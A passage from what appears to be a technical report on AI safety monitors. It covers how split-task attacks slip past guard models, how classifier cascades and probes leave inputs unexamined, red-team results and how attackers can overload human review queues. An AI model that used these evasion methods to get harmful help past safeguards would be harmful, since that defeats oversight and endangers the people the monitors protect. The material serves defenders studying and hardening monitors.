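| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 60% | 73% |
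| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 63% | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28% | 51% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 65% | 78% |

Every model's precision was also higher with six pieces than with two, so the gain in recall did not come from flagging more of everything. The largest Qwen model had the lowest recall throughout, and showing it more pieces helped far more than using it in place of a smaller model. The researchers supplied the right pieces in this test, but a live monitor would first have to find them.

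### How well classifiers detect single pieces

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares how well classifiers detect split prompts and ordinary jailbreaks. The harmful prompts came from questions that leading models refuse, and the benign prompts came from questions that those models answer. Each comparison used the same kind of prompt for both groups, so a classifier could not succeed just by noticing that someone had split a question. The table gives the AUC of Llama-Guard-3-8B.

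| Version of the classifier | Split prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on a fifth of the prompts of each kind | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The released model did only slightly better than chance on split prompts, but the prompts contained more evidence than it used. By the formula above, an AUC of 0.76 requires a distance of at least 0.31, while 0.60 requires only 0.11. A poor AUC for one classifier therefore doesn't prove that detection is impossible. However, the training conditions favored the defender, who had examples from the exact attack used in the test.

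In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They built 91 harmful programming tasks and collected benign requests for the same functions requested in the pieces. A benign request counted as a match only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the piece.

Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, had an AUC of 0.72 when separating requests for these functions from ordinary traffic. Its AUC was 0.66 when separating the attack pieces from the matched benign requests, but the benign requests all began with the same 162 characters of template text, which the attack pieces lacked. Removing that text lowered its AUC to 0.50, which is chance, and lowered the AUC of a simple classifier based on words and characters from nearly 1.00 to 0.49. Anyone who evaluates a monitor on generated data should check for such differences,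 because they can make a detector that performs at chance look almost perfect.

Sun and colleagues also set Granite Guardian's threshold, aiming to block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. In the main test, Granite Guardian blocked about 0.5% of the unrelated requests and none of the matched ones, and every attack succeeded. On a second set of tasks, it blocked attack pieces at 0.9 times the rate of matched benign requests, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.55. The ratio is near 1 partly because the design gives each of the equivalent requests the attacker's role in turn. The results show what happens when benign users ask for the same things as attackers, but not how often they do so in real traffic.

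Newer guards also clear most pieces. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks for agents that use tools such as databases and code repositories. They split each task into an average of about six pieces and showed the pieces to three guards, one at a time.

| Guard | Pieces labelled benign | Agreement with human labels on a sample of 150 |
|---|---|---|
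| Llama Guard 4 12B | 97.3% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | 97.0% | 97.3% |

People who saw the same isolated pieces mostly agreed with the guards, so the guards' decisions are not classification errors in the usual sense. Training a guard to flag such pieces would also make it flag similar requests from benign users.

A monitor that reads an agent's actions may detect more harm than a monitor that reads requests, because an agent can take a plainly harmful step even when no single request asked for the whole harmful aim. Pramod and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for a monitor shown one agent message at a time, compared with 0.96 when it was shown the full history.

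### What an attacker gains from the answers

Splitting a task is worth the trouble only if the answers help the attacker do something they could not do alone. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with them. The attacker uses the weak model to combine the strong model's answers. For a set of harmful tasks *T*, they define misuse uplift as

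*Δ(T) = r<sub>attack</sub>(T) − r<sub>weak</sub>(T)*

Here *r<sub>attack</sub>* is the share of tasks completed correctly with the attack, and *r<sub>weak</sub>* is the share the weak model completes when asked directly. If the weak model can already do the tasks, the uplift is small even when the strong model answers everything.

Measuring uplift therefore requires tasks that are too hard for the weak model and that the strong model refuses. Brown and colleagues produced 50 multiple-choice biology questions in four steps:

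1. GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge to make them more harmful.
2. The researchers kept a question only if three strong models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer.
3. They then kept only questions that a safety-trained Claude model refused.
4. Finally, they kept questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs.

The main text reports 4,800 candidate questions. Of these, 4,042 passed the agreement test, 1,227 of those also drew a refusal, and 50 remained at the end. The appendix instead describes three rounds totaling 7,500 candidates, which left 57 questions before the researchers removed seven near-duplicates. By either count, about 1% of the candidates remained.

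The selection method treats agreement between models as the correct answer, so a shared mistake would enter the answer key. The questions were also chosen partly because Qwen2.5-7B, the weak model in the main experiments, got them wrong. This lowers its baseline and may exaggerate the uplift. With only 50 questions, each one counts for two percentage points.

The table gives the share of questions answered correctly with each approach. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

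| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

Splitting beat jailbreaks by the most on GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question and resisted the jailbreaks best. Splitting did worse than jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most direct questions. The uplift for GPT-5 is smaller than the 50-point gap between direct questions and splitting, because uplift is measured from the weak model's score. If the weak model gets 25% right by guessing among four options, the uplift is about 26 points.

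The uplift can disappear when the attacker's own model is stronger. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger open models in place of the weak one. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions correctly both by itself and with help from GPT-5. Llama-3.1-405B rose from 34% to 71%, partly because it had refused some of the questions when asked directly. As open models improve, the uplift on a fixed set of questions will shrink, so evaluators need to keep replacing the questions with harder tasks.

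#### Results on newer models

Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents on their 253 tasks, both whole and split into pieces, clearing the conversation history between pieces. Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6% to 17% of the split ones, even though refusing a single piece counted as refusing the task. Those six fully completed at most 3% of the whole tasks and between 43% and 68% of the split ones. When a split attack failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake using the tools.

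A small Llama model with its safety training removed refused none of the whole tasks but also completed none. Relative to that baseline, the six agents' uplift is 43 to 68 percentage points. These tasks measure actions in a simulated workplace, so the figures are not comparable with those for the biology questions.

Refusing part of a request may not be enough. Liao and colleagues gave eight models questions split from 600 harmful aims, and the models answered 90% of the questions without any refusal. GPT-5.2 refused 2% outright and partly refused another 19%, more partial refusals than any other model. A panel of language models judged how useful each model's combined answers were for the harmful aim, and GPT-5.2's were still competitive with the others'. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models could give answers that were more useful when combined.

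*Magnet* (2026) reports that splitting a harmful task did not meaningfully raise attack success against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4 in the two scenarios tested. An operator therefore can't infer from results on other models whether a particular system is vulnerable.

### Unjudged pieces and cleared pieces

If a monitor allows inputs that its classifier abstains on, an attacker can get a harmful task past it by splitting the task into pieces that are too short or too ambiguous to judge. Splitting can also make each piece look harmless, so that the classifier confidently clears it. Removing abstention or blocking unjudged inputs helps only against the first method.

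In the earlier token-score example for minimum-length rules, suppose an attacker sends four-token pieces to a monitor that gives no verdict on inputs under 16 tokens and lets them through. If the operator then removes the minimum and uses the threshold of 1.0, the monitor flags 2.3% of benign four-token messages.

| Content of the piece | Passes with the minimum | Passes without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
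| Still reads as harmful (mean score 1) | 100% | 50% |
| Reads as harmless (mean score 0) | 100% | 97.7% |

For the harmless-looking pieces, the change mostly replaces "not judged" with "judged safe" in the records. Coverage rises to 100%, but nearly as many pieces get through as before. If the operator had kept the minimum and blocked everything below it, the monitor would have stopped both kinds of piece, but also every short message from benign users.

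Operators can find out which problem they have by running split tasks through the monitor and recording whether it flags, clears or declines to judge each piece. The guard results of Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that clearing is the main problem, at least for pieces written as complete instructions. Qwen3Guard labelled 96.5% of those pieces benign. Unless the researchers counted its "controversial" label as benign, at most 3.5% of the pieces received that label, so strict mode could have stopped few of them.

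An attacker usually needs every piece to get through, so the monitor has several chances to stop the task. Suppose a task has six pieces, the outcomes are independent and the attacker does not retry. If the classifier clears 97% of pieces and the system blocks the rest, the task still gets through 83% of the time. If the classifier clears only half of the pieces and abstains on the rest, every task gets through when the system allows unjudged inputs by default, but fewer than 2% do when it blocks them. To stop pieces that the classifier clears, the operator needs evidence from outside the piece, such as the user's other requests or what the agent does with them.

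## Cheap first-stage filters that decide what is examined

The most accurate safety classifiers are large language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that running one on every exchange can double the cost of a service if the classifier is as capable as the model it protects. Operators therefore often use a cascade, in which a cheap first classifier decides which exchanges to escalate to the better one. The rest go through without that second check.

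### Why a second stage cannot repair a first-stage miss

In the simplest design, a cascade handles each input as follows:

1. The cheap classifier scores the input.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the system allows the input and does nothing more.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the expensive classifier reads the input and decides whether to block it.

Step 2 works like an abstention rule for the compute-heavy classifier, with unexamined traffic allowed by default. The classifier's coverage is the share of traffic that reaches it, which may be a tenth or less. We can't infer anything about the rest from its accuracy on that share.

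Let *r<sub>1</sub>* be the share of harmful inputs that the first stage escalates and *r<sub>2</sub>* the share of those that the second stage blocks. Then

*system recall = r<sub>1</sub> · r<sub>2</sub>*

With *r<sub>1</sub>* = 0.96 and *r<sub>2</sub>* = 0.90, system recall is 0.864, so 13.6% of harmful inputs get through. Of all harmful inputs, 4% never reach the second stage, and 9.6% reach it but are wrongly cleared. Even a perfect second stage would raise recall only to 0.96.

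An operator has to measure *r<sub>2</sub>* on the inputs that reach the second stage, because the first stage changes the mix. Suppose the second-stage classifier would catch 90% of harmful inputs if it ran on all of them, and the first stage drops 4% of them. The cascade still catches 90% if the classifier would have missed that 4% anyway, but only 86% if it would have caught them all. A first-stage filter therefore lowers the catch rate least when it misses the same inputs as the classifier behind it.

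False-alarm rates multiply in the same way, which is why the design is attractive. If the first stage escalates 10% of benign inputs and the second refuses 1% of those, the system refuses only 0.1% of benign inputs.

### Filtering by topic or by signs of harm

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the first stage is a fast classifier that checks every conversation for content related to biological and chemical risks or to cybersecurity. If it finds any, a reasoning model determines which category of a written threat taxonomy, if any, the response belongs to, and blocks high-risk responses. This reasoning model resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety classifier that works from a written policy. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the filter comes first because running such a model on all of a platform's content would take too much time and computation.

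The system card reports the combined recall of the two stages on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The examples came from borderline production traffic, OpenAI's investigations, and synthetic data.

| Domain | Prompts | Responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

System recall cannot exceed first-stage recall, so the topic filter must have escalated at least 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The card doesn't report the filter's recall separately, so it is unclear which stage most needs improvement. If the filter escalates 82% of harmful cybersecurity examples, a perfect reasoning model would add less than two points. If it escalates 98%, most of the misses come from the reasoning model, and a better one could add up to 17 points.

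The overall figures presumably count an example as caught when the monitor flags either the prompt or the response. If the two checks missed examples independently, together they would catch about 99% in biology and 95% in cybersecurity. The reported figures are lower, so the two checks seem to miss many of the same examples. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the response check raises the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

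#### Activation classifiers

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the main model's internal activations, much like Anthropic's probe. On the two larger models, Sol and Terra, some of these classifiers detect sensitive topics alongside the older filter, and a flag from either is enough to escalate. Combining filters this way can only raise first-stage recall, but it also leads to more escalations.

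Others look for signs that the model is about to produce something harmful. When one detects such signs, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then blocks or resumes it. OpenAI applies this arrangement only to higher-risk uses, and has to train the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage monitor and activation classifiers for the company's September model.

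The UK AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards with unusual access, including live feedback on the classifiers' labels. In every round, it found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests, and it often found them within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find more. The tests covered the safeguards as a whole, so the results do not show whether the attacks evaded the topic filter or caused the reasoning model to misclassify them.

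#### What each filter tends to leave unexamined

Cunningham and colleagues contrast Anthropic's first stage, which checks directly for harm or attempted attacks, with OpenAI's topic filter. The likely gaps below follow from the two designs, not from a head-to-head test.

| Kind of input | Topic filter | Harm filter |
|---|---|---|
| A plain technical question on a sensitive subject, with an innocent reading | Usually escalates | Often leaves unexamined |
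| A request that replaces sensitive terms with innocent ones | May leave unexamined | May escalate, if the disguise itself looks like an attack |
| A new style of attack on a listed subject | Escalates if the subject is still recognisable | May leave unexamined |
| A piece of a split task with no sensitive vocabulary | Usually leaves unexamined | Usually leaves unexamined |
| A harm outside the subjects or policies covered | Leaves unexamined | Usually leaves unexamined |

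A topic filter has an advantage against decomposition attacks whose pieces stay on the sensitive subject, because it sends each piece to the reasoning model, however harmless the piece looks. The reasoning model may still clear the piece, but it can consider it alongside the rest of the conversation. A harm filter is more likely to miss such pieces, as the guards that Kothamasu and colleagues tested did. However, a first stage with a much lower threshold would escalate more of them than those guards flagged.

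The more common a topic is, the more conversations a topic filter selects for examination. Few people ask a chatbot about pathogens, so an operator can examine most conversations that mention them. This is harder for cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cybersecurity requests look very similar to common defensive work and somewhat similar to ordinary coding, which is even more common. An operator must either define the topic broadly and examine a lot of innocent programming, or define it narrowly and miss attacks that look like programming.

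### Two cascades from Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues built and attacked two cascades meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both improve on a single exchange classifier, which reads the model's answer together with the request and is accurate but takes a lot of compute.

In the earlier cascade, both stages are language models, and the first costs about a third as much to run as the second. The first stage sends about 10% of traffic onward. Taking the cost of running the second stage on everything as 1, the cost of the cascade is

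*1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43*

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model alone would have cut compute to a third, so adding a first stage only roughly halved what remained. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute because it reads everything, even though it uses less compute per input.

In the production system, the first stage is the linear probe described earlier, which reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected model, at almost no extra cost. For exchanges that the probe escalates, the system combines both stages' scores:

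*final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score*

In the simple design, a fooled second stage can overrule the first. When the final score is a weighted sum of the probe and classifier scores, an attacker whose exchange is escalated has to keep that sum low. If the probe score is 2 and the classifier score is −2, the final score is 0.2, slightly on the harmful side of zero. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On past attacks, their rankings of exchanges agreed less than those of two external classifiers. But an exchange that the probe does not escalate never gets a classifier score, so combining scores cannot help catch it.

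Anthropic ran the production system on live traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the system's compute on the scale above is about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier cascade's and about a fortieth of the single exchange classifier's.

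#### What the red-team results can support

Anthropic paid people to try to make each system answer eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's according to an automated score. The table includes the company's previous system, which used separate classifiers for requests and answers. The last column adds 95% intervals, calculated by assuming that vulnerabilities are found independently and at a constant rate.

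| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

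The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the two cascades were equally robust, the production system would still have at most one of their six vulnerabilities about half the time, because it received fewer of the queries. The previous system had 13 vulnerabilities, but if it and the production system were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the production system would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. These percentages understate the uncertainty, because attackers learn from one another and from earlier rounds. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds, and the systems protected different Claude models.

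The figures indicate that cost fell by a factor of about 40, with no sign of a large loss of robustness. No paid tester found one attack that worked on all eight questions against either cascade. Expert testers outside the programme later found such attacks on the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Gemini probes and long inputs

A first-stage filter can also miss harmful inputs because its training text differs from the inputs it screens. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training directly on long prompts would have helped, but it raised the cost of training more than tenfold for similar results.

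Much of the trouble comes from how a probe combines its token scores into one. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 1 and all the others score 0. The average is 0.1 over a 100-token prompt but 0.001 over a 10,000-token prompt, so a short harmful passage barely changes the average of a long document. Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token, but Kramár and colleagues found that they raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

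They tried two main replacements:

- **MultiMax** uses several learned scoring rules. For each rule it takes the highest score that any token receives, and it adds up these maxima. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute them.
- **Max of rolling means** computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. In the example, that is 1 whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 10,000.

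They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs, to search for probe designs automatically, and found one that beat the existing baselines. The new designs handled changes in length better, but handling other changes in the data, such as multi-turn conversations, also required more varied training examples.

Taking a maximum also has a drawback, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by luck. In the earlier token-score example, where benign tokens have a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten tokens exceeds 1 about 0.08% of the time. A benign 100-token prompt contains ten separate windows of this size and has a 0.8% chance of a false alarm, while a benign 10,000-token prompt contains a thousand and has a 54% chance. Trained probes are much less noisy, but operators should still measure false alarms at each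 length. In a first stage, the extra false alarms would only lead to more escalations.

#### Escalating only the uncertain middle

Kramár and colleagues combine the probe with a language model by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision. It therefore escalates uncertain cases, as in Chow's rule, whereas Anthropic's system also escalates the exchanges its probe scores as most harmful.

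This changes the recall formula. If a share *h* of harmful inputs scores above the upper threshold and a share *m* falls in the middle, then

*system recall = h + m · r<sub>2</sub>*

With *h* = 0.5, *m* = 0.46 and *r<sub>2</sub>* = 0.9, recall is 0.914, compared with 0.864 when the second stage also decides the high-scoring half. The cascade can catch more than the language model would by reading everything, because the model cannot wrongly clear inputs that the probe scores above the upper threshold. The 4% of harmful inputs below the lower threshold get through in either design. The drawback for users is that the language model also cannot clear a benign prompt that scores above the upper threshold.

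The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

The probes read only prompts, so they cannot catch harm that first appears in the answer. Kramár and colleagues also state that the new designs do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to them.

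### Where to set the first threshold

When the second stage of a cascade makes every decision to block, an operator should set the first stage's threshold to escalate a chosen share of attacks, then check whether they can afford to run the second stage on the resulting volume. Operators usually set a classifier's threshold by how many false alarms users will tolerate, but that method doesn't suit this first stage. Its false alarms only add inputs for the second stage to check, whereas the attacks it misses never reach the second stage.

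Cunningham and colleagues followed this rule for their two-stage cascade. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. They set the second so that the second-stage classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, if it read every conversation. The cascade blocks only what both stages flag, so it cannot refuse more than 0.1% of those conversations, however low the first threshold is.

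The measure used to compare probes matters for the same reason. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which false alarms on harmless prompts count most. This measure suits a probe that makes decisions alone. A team choosing a first-stage probe should compare how much traffic each candidate must escalate to reach, say, 99% recall, and may find that a different one is best.

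Cost still limits how low the threshold can go. When the first stage is a probe, nearly all the cost comes from the second stage, so doubling the share of inputs escalated roughly doubles the total. Each further gain in recall also requires more escalations than the last. The table assumes a good first stage whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for benign inputs and 4 for harmful ones. It also assumes that the second stage blocks 90% of the harmful inputs it receives.

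| First-stage recall | Benign traffic escalated | System recall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| 96% | 1.2% | 86.4% |
| 99% | 4.7% | 89.1% |
| 99.9% | 18% | 89.9% |

Raising first-stage recall from 96% to 99% adds 2.7 points to system recall for about four times the cost. Raising it further to 99.9% nearly quadruples the cost again but adds only 0.8 points. With first-stage recall at 99%, improving second-stage recall from 90% to 95% would add almost 5 points, so the money is better spent on the second stage.

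Judging by Anthropic's figures, a service with a cheap probe can probably escalate more traffic before cost becomes prohibitive. By the arithmetic above, the production system could escalate about 43% of traffic, nearly eight times as much as it does, before it cost as much as the two-stage cascade. An operator may also decide that a risk justifies a much higher cost. OpenAI monitors nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for signs that the model is acting outside its instructions, and acknowledges a "significant compute cost".

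When a first-stage activation classifier flags a harmless answer, the user may have to wait for the second check, even if that check clears the answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity. An operator who sets a low first-stage threshold therefore needs a fast second stage, or must let the answer continue during the check and accept that some harmful text will reach the user.

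The reliability of a threshold set by recall on attacks also depends on how well those attacks represent later ones. A first stage that escalates 99% of last year's jailbreaks may escalate far fewer of next year's. The automated search by Kisielewicz and colleagues got 43% of unfamiliar attacks past the fast web-traffic model. Even a perfect examiner that read only what that model escalated would then have caught at most 57% of them.

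## What to do with inputs the classifier will not judge

Some inputs still have no verdict after every classifier in a system has run. If the operator allows these inputs by default, attackers can use them to harm people. Blocking them may deny ordinary users' legitimate requests, and reviewing them further costs the operator money.

### The defaults compared

The table splits escalation into two rows and adds the options of answering with a weaker model and of allowing the input but reviewing it later.

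| Default | Attackers | Ordinary users | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Succeed whenever they cause an abstention | Notice nothing | None at first |
| Block | Gain nothing | Lose harmless requests | Complaints and appeals |
| Stronger model | Must also fool that model | Wait briefly | Extra compute |
| Person | Must fool or exhaust the reviewer | Wait longer and lose some privacy | Wages |
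| Ask the user | Say yes, if they are the user | Face interruptions | Little |
| Weaker model | Get only what that model can provide | Get a less capable answer | A second run |
| Allow, review later | Succeed, but may lose the account | Notice nothing at the time | Wages or compute, with less time pressure |

Suppose a service handles one million messages a day and its classifier abstains on 2% of them, or 20,000, of which 100 are harmful. If a miss counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 1 and a review as 0.2, as in the earlier example, then allowing all 20,000 gives a daily loss of 10,000 and blocking them all gives 19,900. Sending them to reviewers who miss 5% of the harmful messages reduces the loss to 4,500. Sending them instead to a stronger model that adds a loss of 0.01 per message, misses 10% of the harmful ones and blocks 1% of the rest reduces it to about 1,400.

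The default also affects how many harmful messages attackers send. If they learn that unjudged messages are allowed and send 900 more harmful ones, the loss from allowing rises to 100,000, while the loss from blocking stays at 19,900.

Large platforms use several of these defaults. According to YouTube's help page *How YouTube reviews content*, its automated systems mostly flag videos for a trained reviewer to check before YouTube acts on them. Meta told the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed moderation decisions, that it removes content when the user's intention is unclear. In the case before the board, two reviewers had wrongly removed a post that was allowed under an exception for reporting.

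When Claude Fable 5's safeguards stop a biology request, the system can rerun it on Claude Opus 5, a weaker model, according to Anthropic's help page. This fallback limits an attacker to Opus 5's abilities, which may still be considerable, as the earlier split-task results showed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that a very broad biology classifier let the company release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier, and that the company later rewrote the rules to exempt more harmless uses.

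### Learning which cases to send to a person

Safety-Flag showed that a model's confidence is only a rough guide to its errors. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, therefore combined several signals. They trained a simple linear model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict is correct, using:

- the probability of the chosen answer, its lead over the runner-up, and how widely the model spread its probability over the alternatives
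- the confidence from 0 to 100 that the model states with its verdict
- whether the model answered "inconclusive", and whether it gave missing evidence or a gap in the policy as the reason

The last signal also helps with routing, since cases with missing evidence can go to a senior reviewer, but policy gaps should go to someone who can change the policy. Bachar and colleagues left out signals from written-out reasoning because asking the models to reason made them more confident without making that confidence more accurate.

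The system sends a verdict to a person when its predicted chance of being correct is below a threshold. Bachar and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised

*C = m · (errors missed) + (v − m) · (errors caught) + v · (correct verdicts reviewed)*

Here *m* is the cost of an undetected error, estimated from lost customers. The cost of a review, *v*, is based on reviewers' pay and is set at about 0.64 of *m*.

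The tests of the method used 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The text test set had about 900 verdicts, 150 of them wrong. Trusting every verdict from GPT-4o mini cost $127. Using the best single signal cost $132, and using the combined signals cost $38, a reported saving of 71%.

The formula understates the total cost because it deducts each caught error twice, once by leaving it out of the first term and once by subtracting *m* in the second. The 148 reviews behind the $38 figure would cost $80 by themselves, at about $0.54 each. The 45 missed errors add $38, which brings the total to $118. That is 43% less than the $207 for the best single signal and 7% less than the cost of trusting everything.

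The table compares the number of reviews with the number of errors caught, which follows from the reported F1 scores.

| Moderation model | Reviews, best single signal | Errors caught | Reviews, combined signals | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 331 | 117 | 148 | 105 |
| GPT-4o | 275 | 123 | 151 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 258 | 126 | 212 | 123 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 248 | 120 | 162 | 108 |
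| Qwen3-14B | 84 | 49 | 205 | 113 |

For four of the five models, combining signals required less review and found nearly as many errors or somewhat fewer. But when a review costs 64% as much as an error, reviewing lowers the total cost only if more than 64% of the reviewed verdicts are wrong. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite met that condition. For the other three, trusting every verdict would have cost less.

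In the safety example above, a review counts as only 0.2% as bad as a miss, so the operator of such a monitor could keep the same signals but would have to escalate far more often.

Results on the videos were mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the combined signals cut reviews from 90 to 20 and lowered *C* from $51 to $40, but they caught only 8 of the 45 errors, down from 30. An operator who looked only at the cost would have adopted a much weaker safeguard. The tests also didn't include an attacker, who could try to manipulate the signals as Montreuil and colleagues did with their router.

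### Why asking and refusing need separate meanings

A guard for an AI agent can run a proposed action, ask about it or refuse it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small guard model to choose between the three before each step:

1. An agent carried out tasks in real office software, such as file sharing and health records, on the researchers' own servers and without a safety check.
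2. Two language models labelled each step "execute", "ask" or "refuse", using a list of fourteen patterns. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.
3. The researchers added examples from five public benchmarks, labelled in the same way.
4. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on 7,767 of the resulting 9,203 records.

The "ask" patterns include a payment with no amount, a file name that matches two files, and a request from someone who may lack the authority to make it. An answer from the right person can make these actions acceptable. The "refuse" patterns cover actions that no answer can make acceptable, such as sending internal data to an outsider or destroying audit records.

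A guard with only one "unsafe" label has to treat legitimate requests that need one more detail the same way as dangerous ones. If it refuses both, it stops legitimate work. If it asks the user about both, a careless or hostile user can approve a data leak.

Safety Sentry refuses when "refuse" is the most probable of its three answers. Otherwise it computes

*q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))*

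and runs the action if *q* is at least a threshold *τ*. The operator can lower *τ* to get fewer questions without turning any refusal into permission. However, the formula ignores whatever probability of refusal remains. With probabilities of 0.46 for "execute", 0.20 for "ask" and 0.34 for "refuse", *q* is 0.70, so at the paper's threshold of 0.68 the action runs without a question. An operator could add a rule to ask whenever the probability of refusal exceeds a set limit.

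| Guard | Accuracy | Harmful actions refused | Asks when it should execute | Executes when it should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91% | 93% | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 82% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 52% | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 52% | 56% | 23% | 47% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry, because only it was trained on labels of this kind. On an e-mail service held out of training, it was 85% accurate and Claude Opus 4.7 was 81% accurate. With only 198 records, that gap could be due to chance. The guard took 1.57 seconds per step, which adds about 42% to the agent's own time.

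The guard also reads a note on the user's preferences, so it can ask a cautious user about an action that another user has approved in advance. When Chen and colleagues made these notes contradictory or outdated, accuracy on 100 examples fell from 87% to 81%, and the share of harmful actions refused fell from 92% to 88%.

### Who receives the question

Asking the user for permission when the classifier abstains works as a safeguard only if the user wants to prevent the harm. In a prompt injection, the user is the likely victim and has a reason to say no. When the user is the attacker, asking gives no protection and may help them by revealing which requests the classifier abstained on.

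When a classifier abstains, the operator can check with someone other than the user, such as the owner of the data, the account's administrator or the manager whose approval the user claims to have. A public chatbot often has no such person available, so the operator has to escalate or block the input instead. Asking the user about their purpose can still clarify an honest request, but the system should treat the answer as unverified.

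Users may carelessly approve a dangerous command even when they would be the ones harmed. Anthropic placed one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Real users approve nearly all permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few larger decisions.

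### When the review queue overflows

A reviewer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. At that rate, the 20,000 unjudged messages in the earlier example would take 50 reviewers.

An attacker who sends 20,000 messages a day that the classifier will not judge adds only 2% to total traffic but doubles the number sent for review. Ordinary cases already take all the time of 50 reviewers, so the backlog grows by 20,000 a day and never clears, even if the attack stops after one day. With 55 reviewers, clearing the backlog from a one-day attack takes ten days.

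The result depends on whether the system allows or blocks the escalated cases that reviewers don't reach. If it allows them, about half of the messages the classifier didn't judge go through unread, so the attacker has made escalation the same as approval for half the queue. If it blocks them, about 10,000 ordinary messages a day don't get through. If reviewers try to keep up, they have 36 seconds per case and will make more mistakes.

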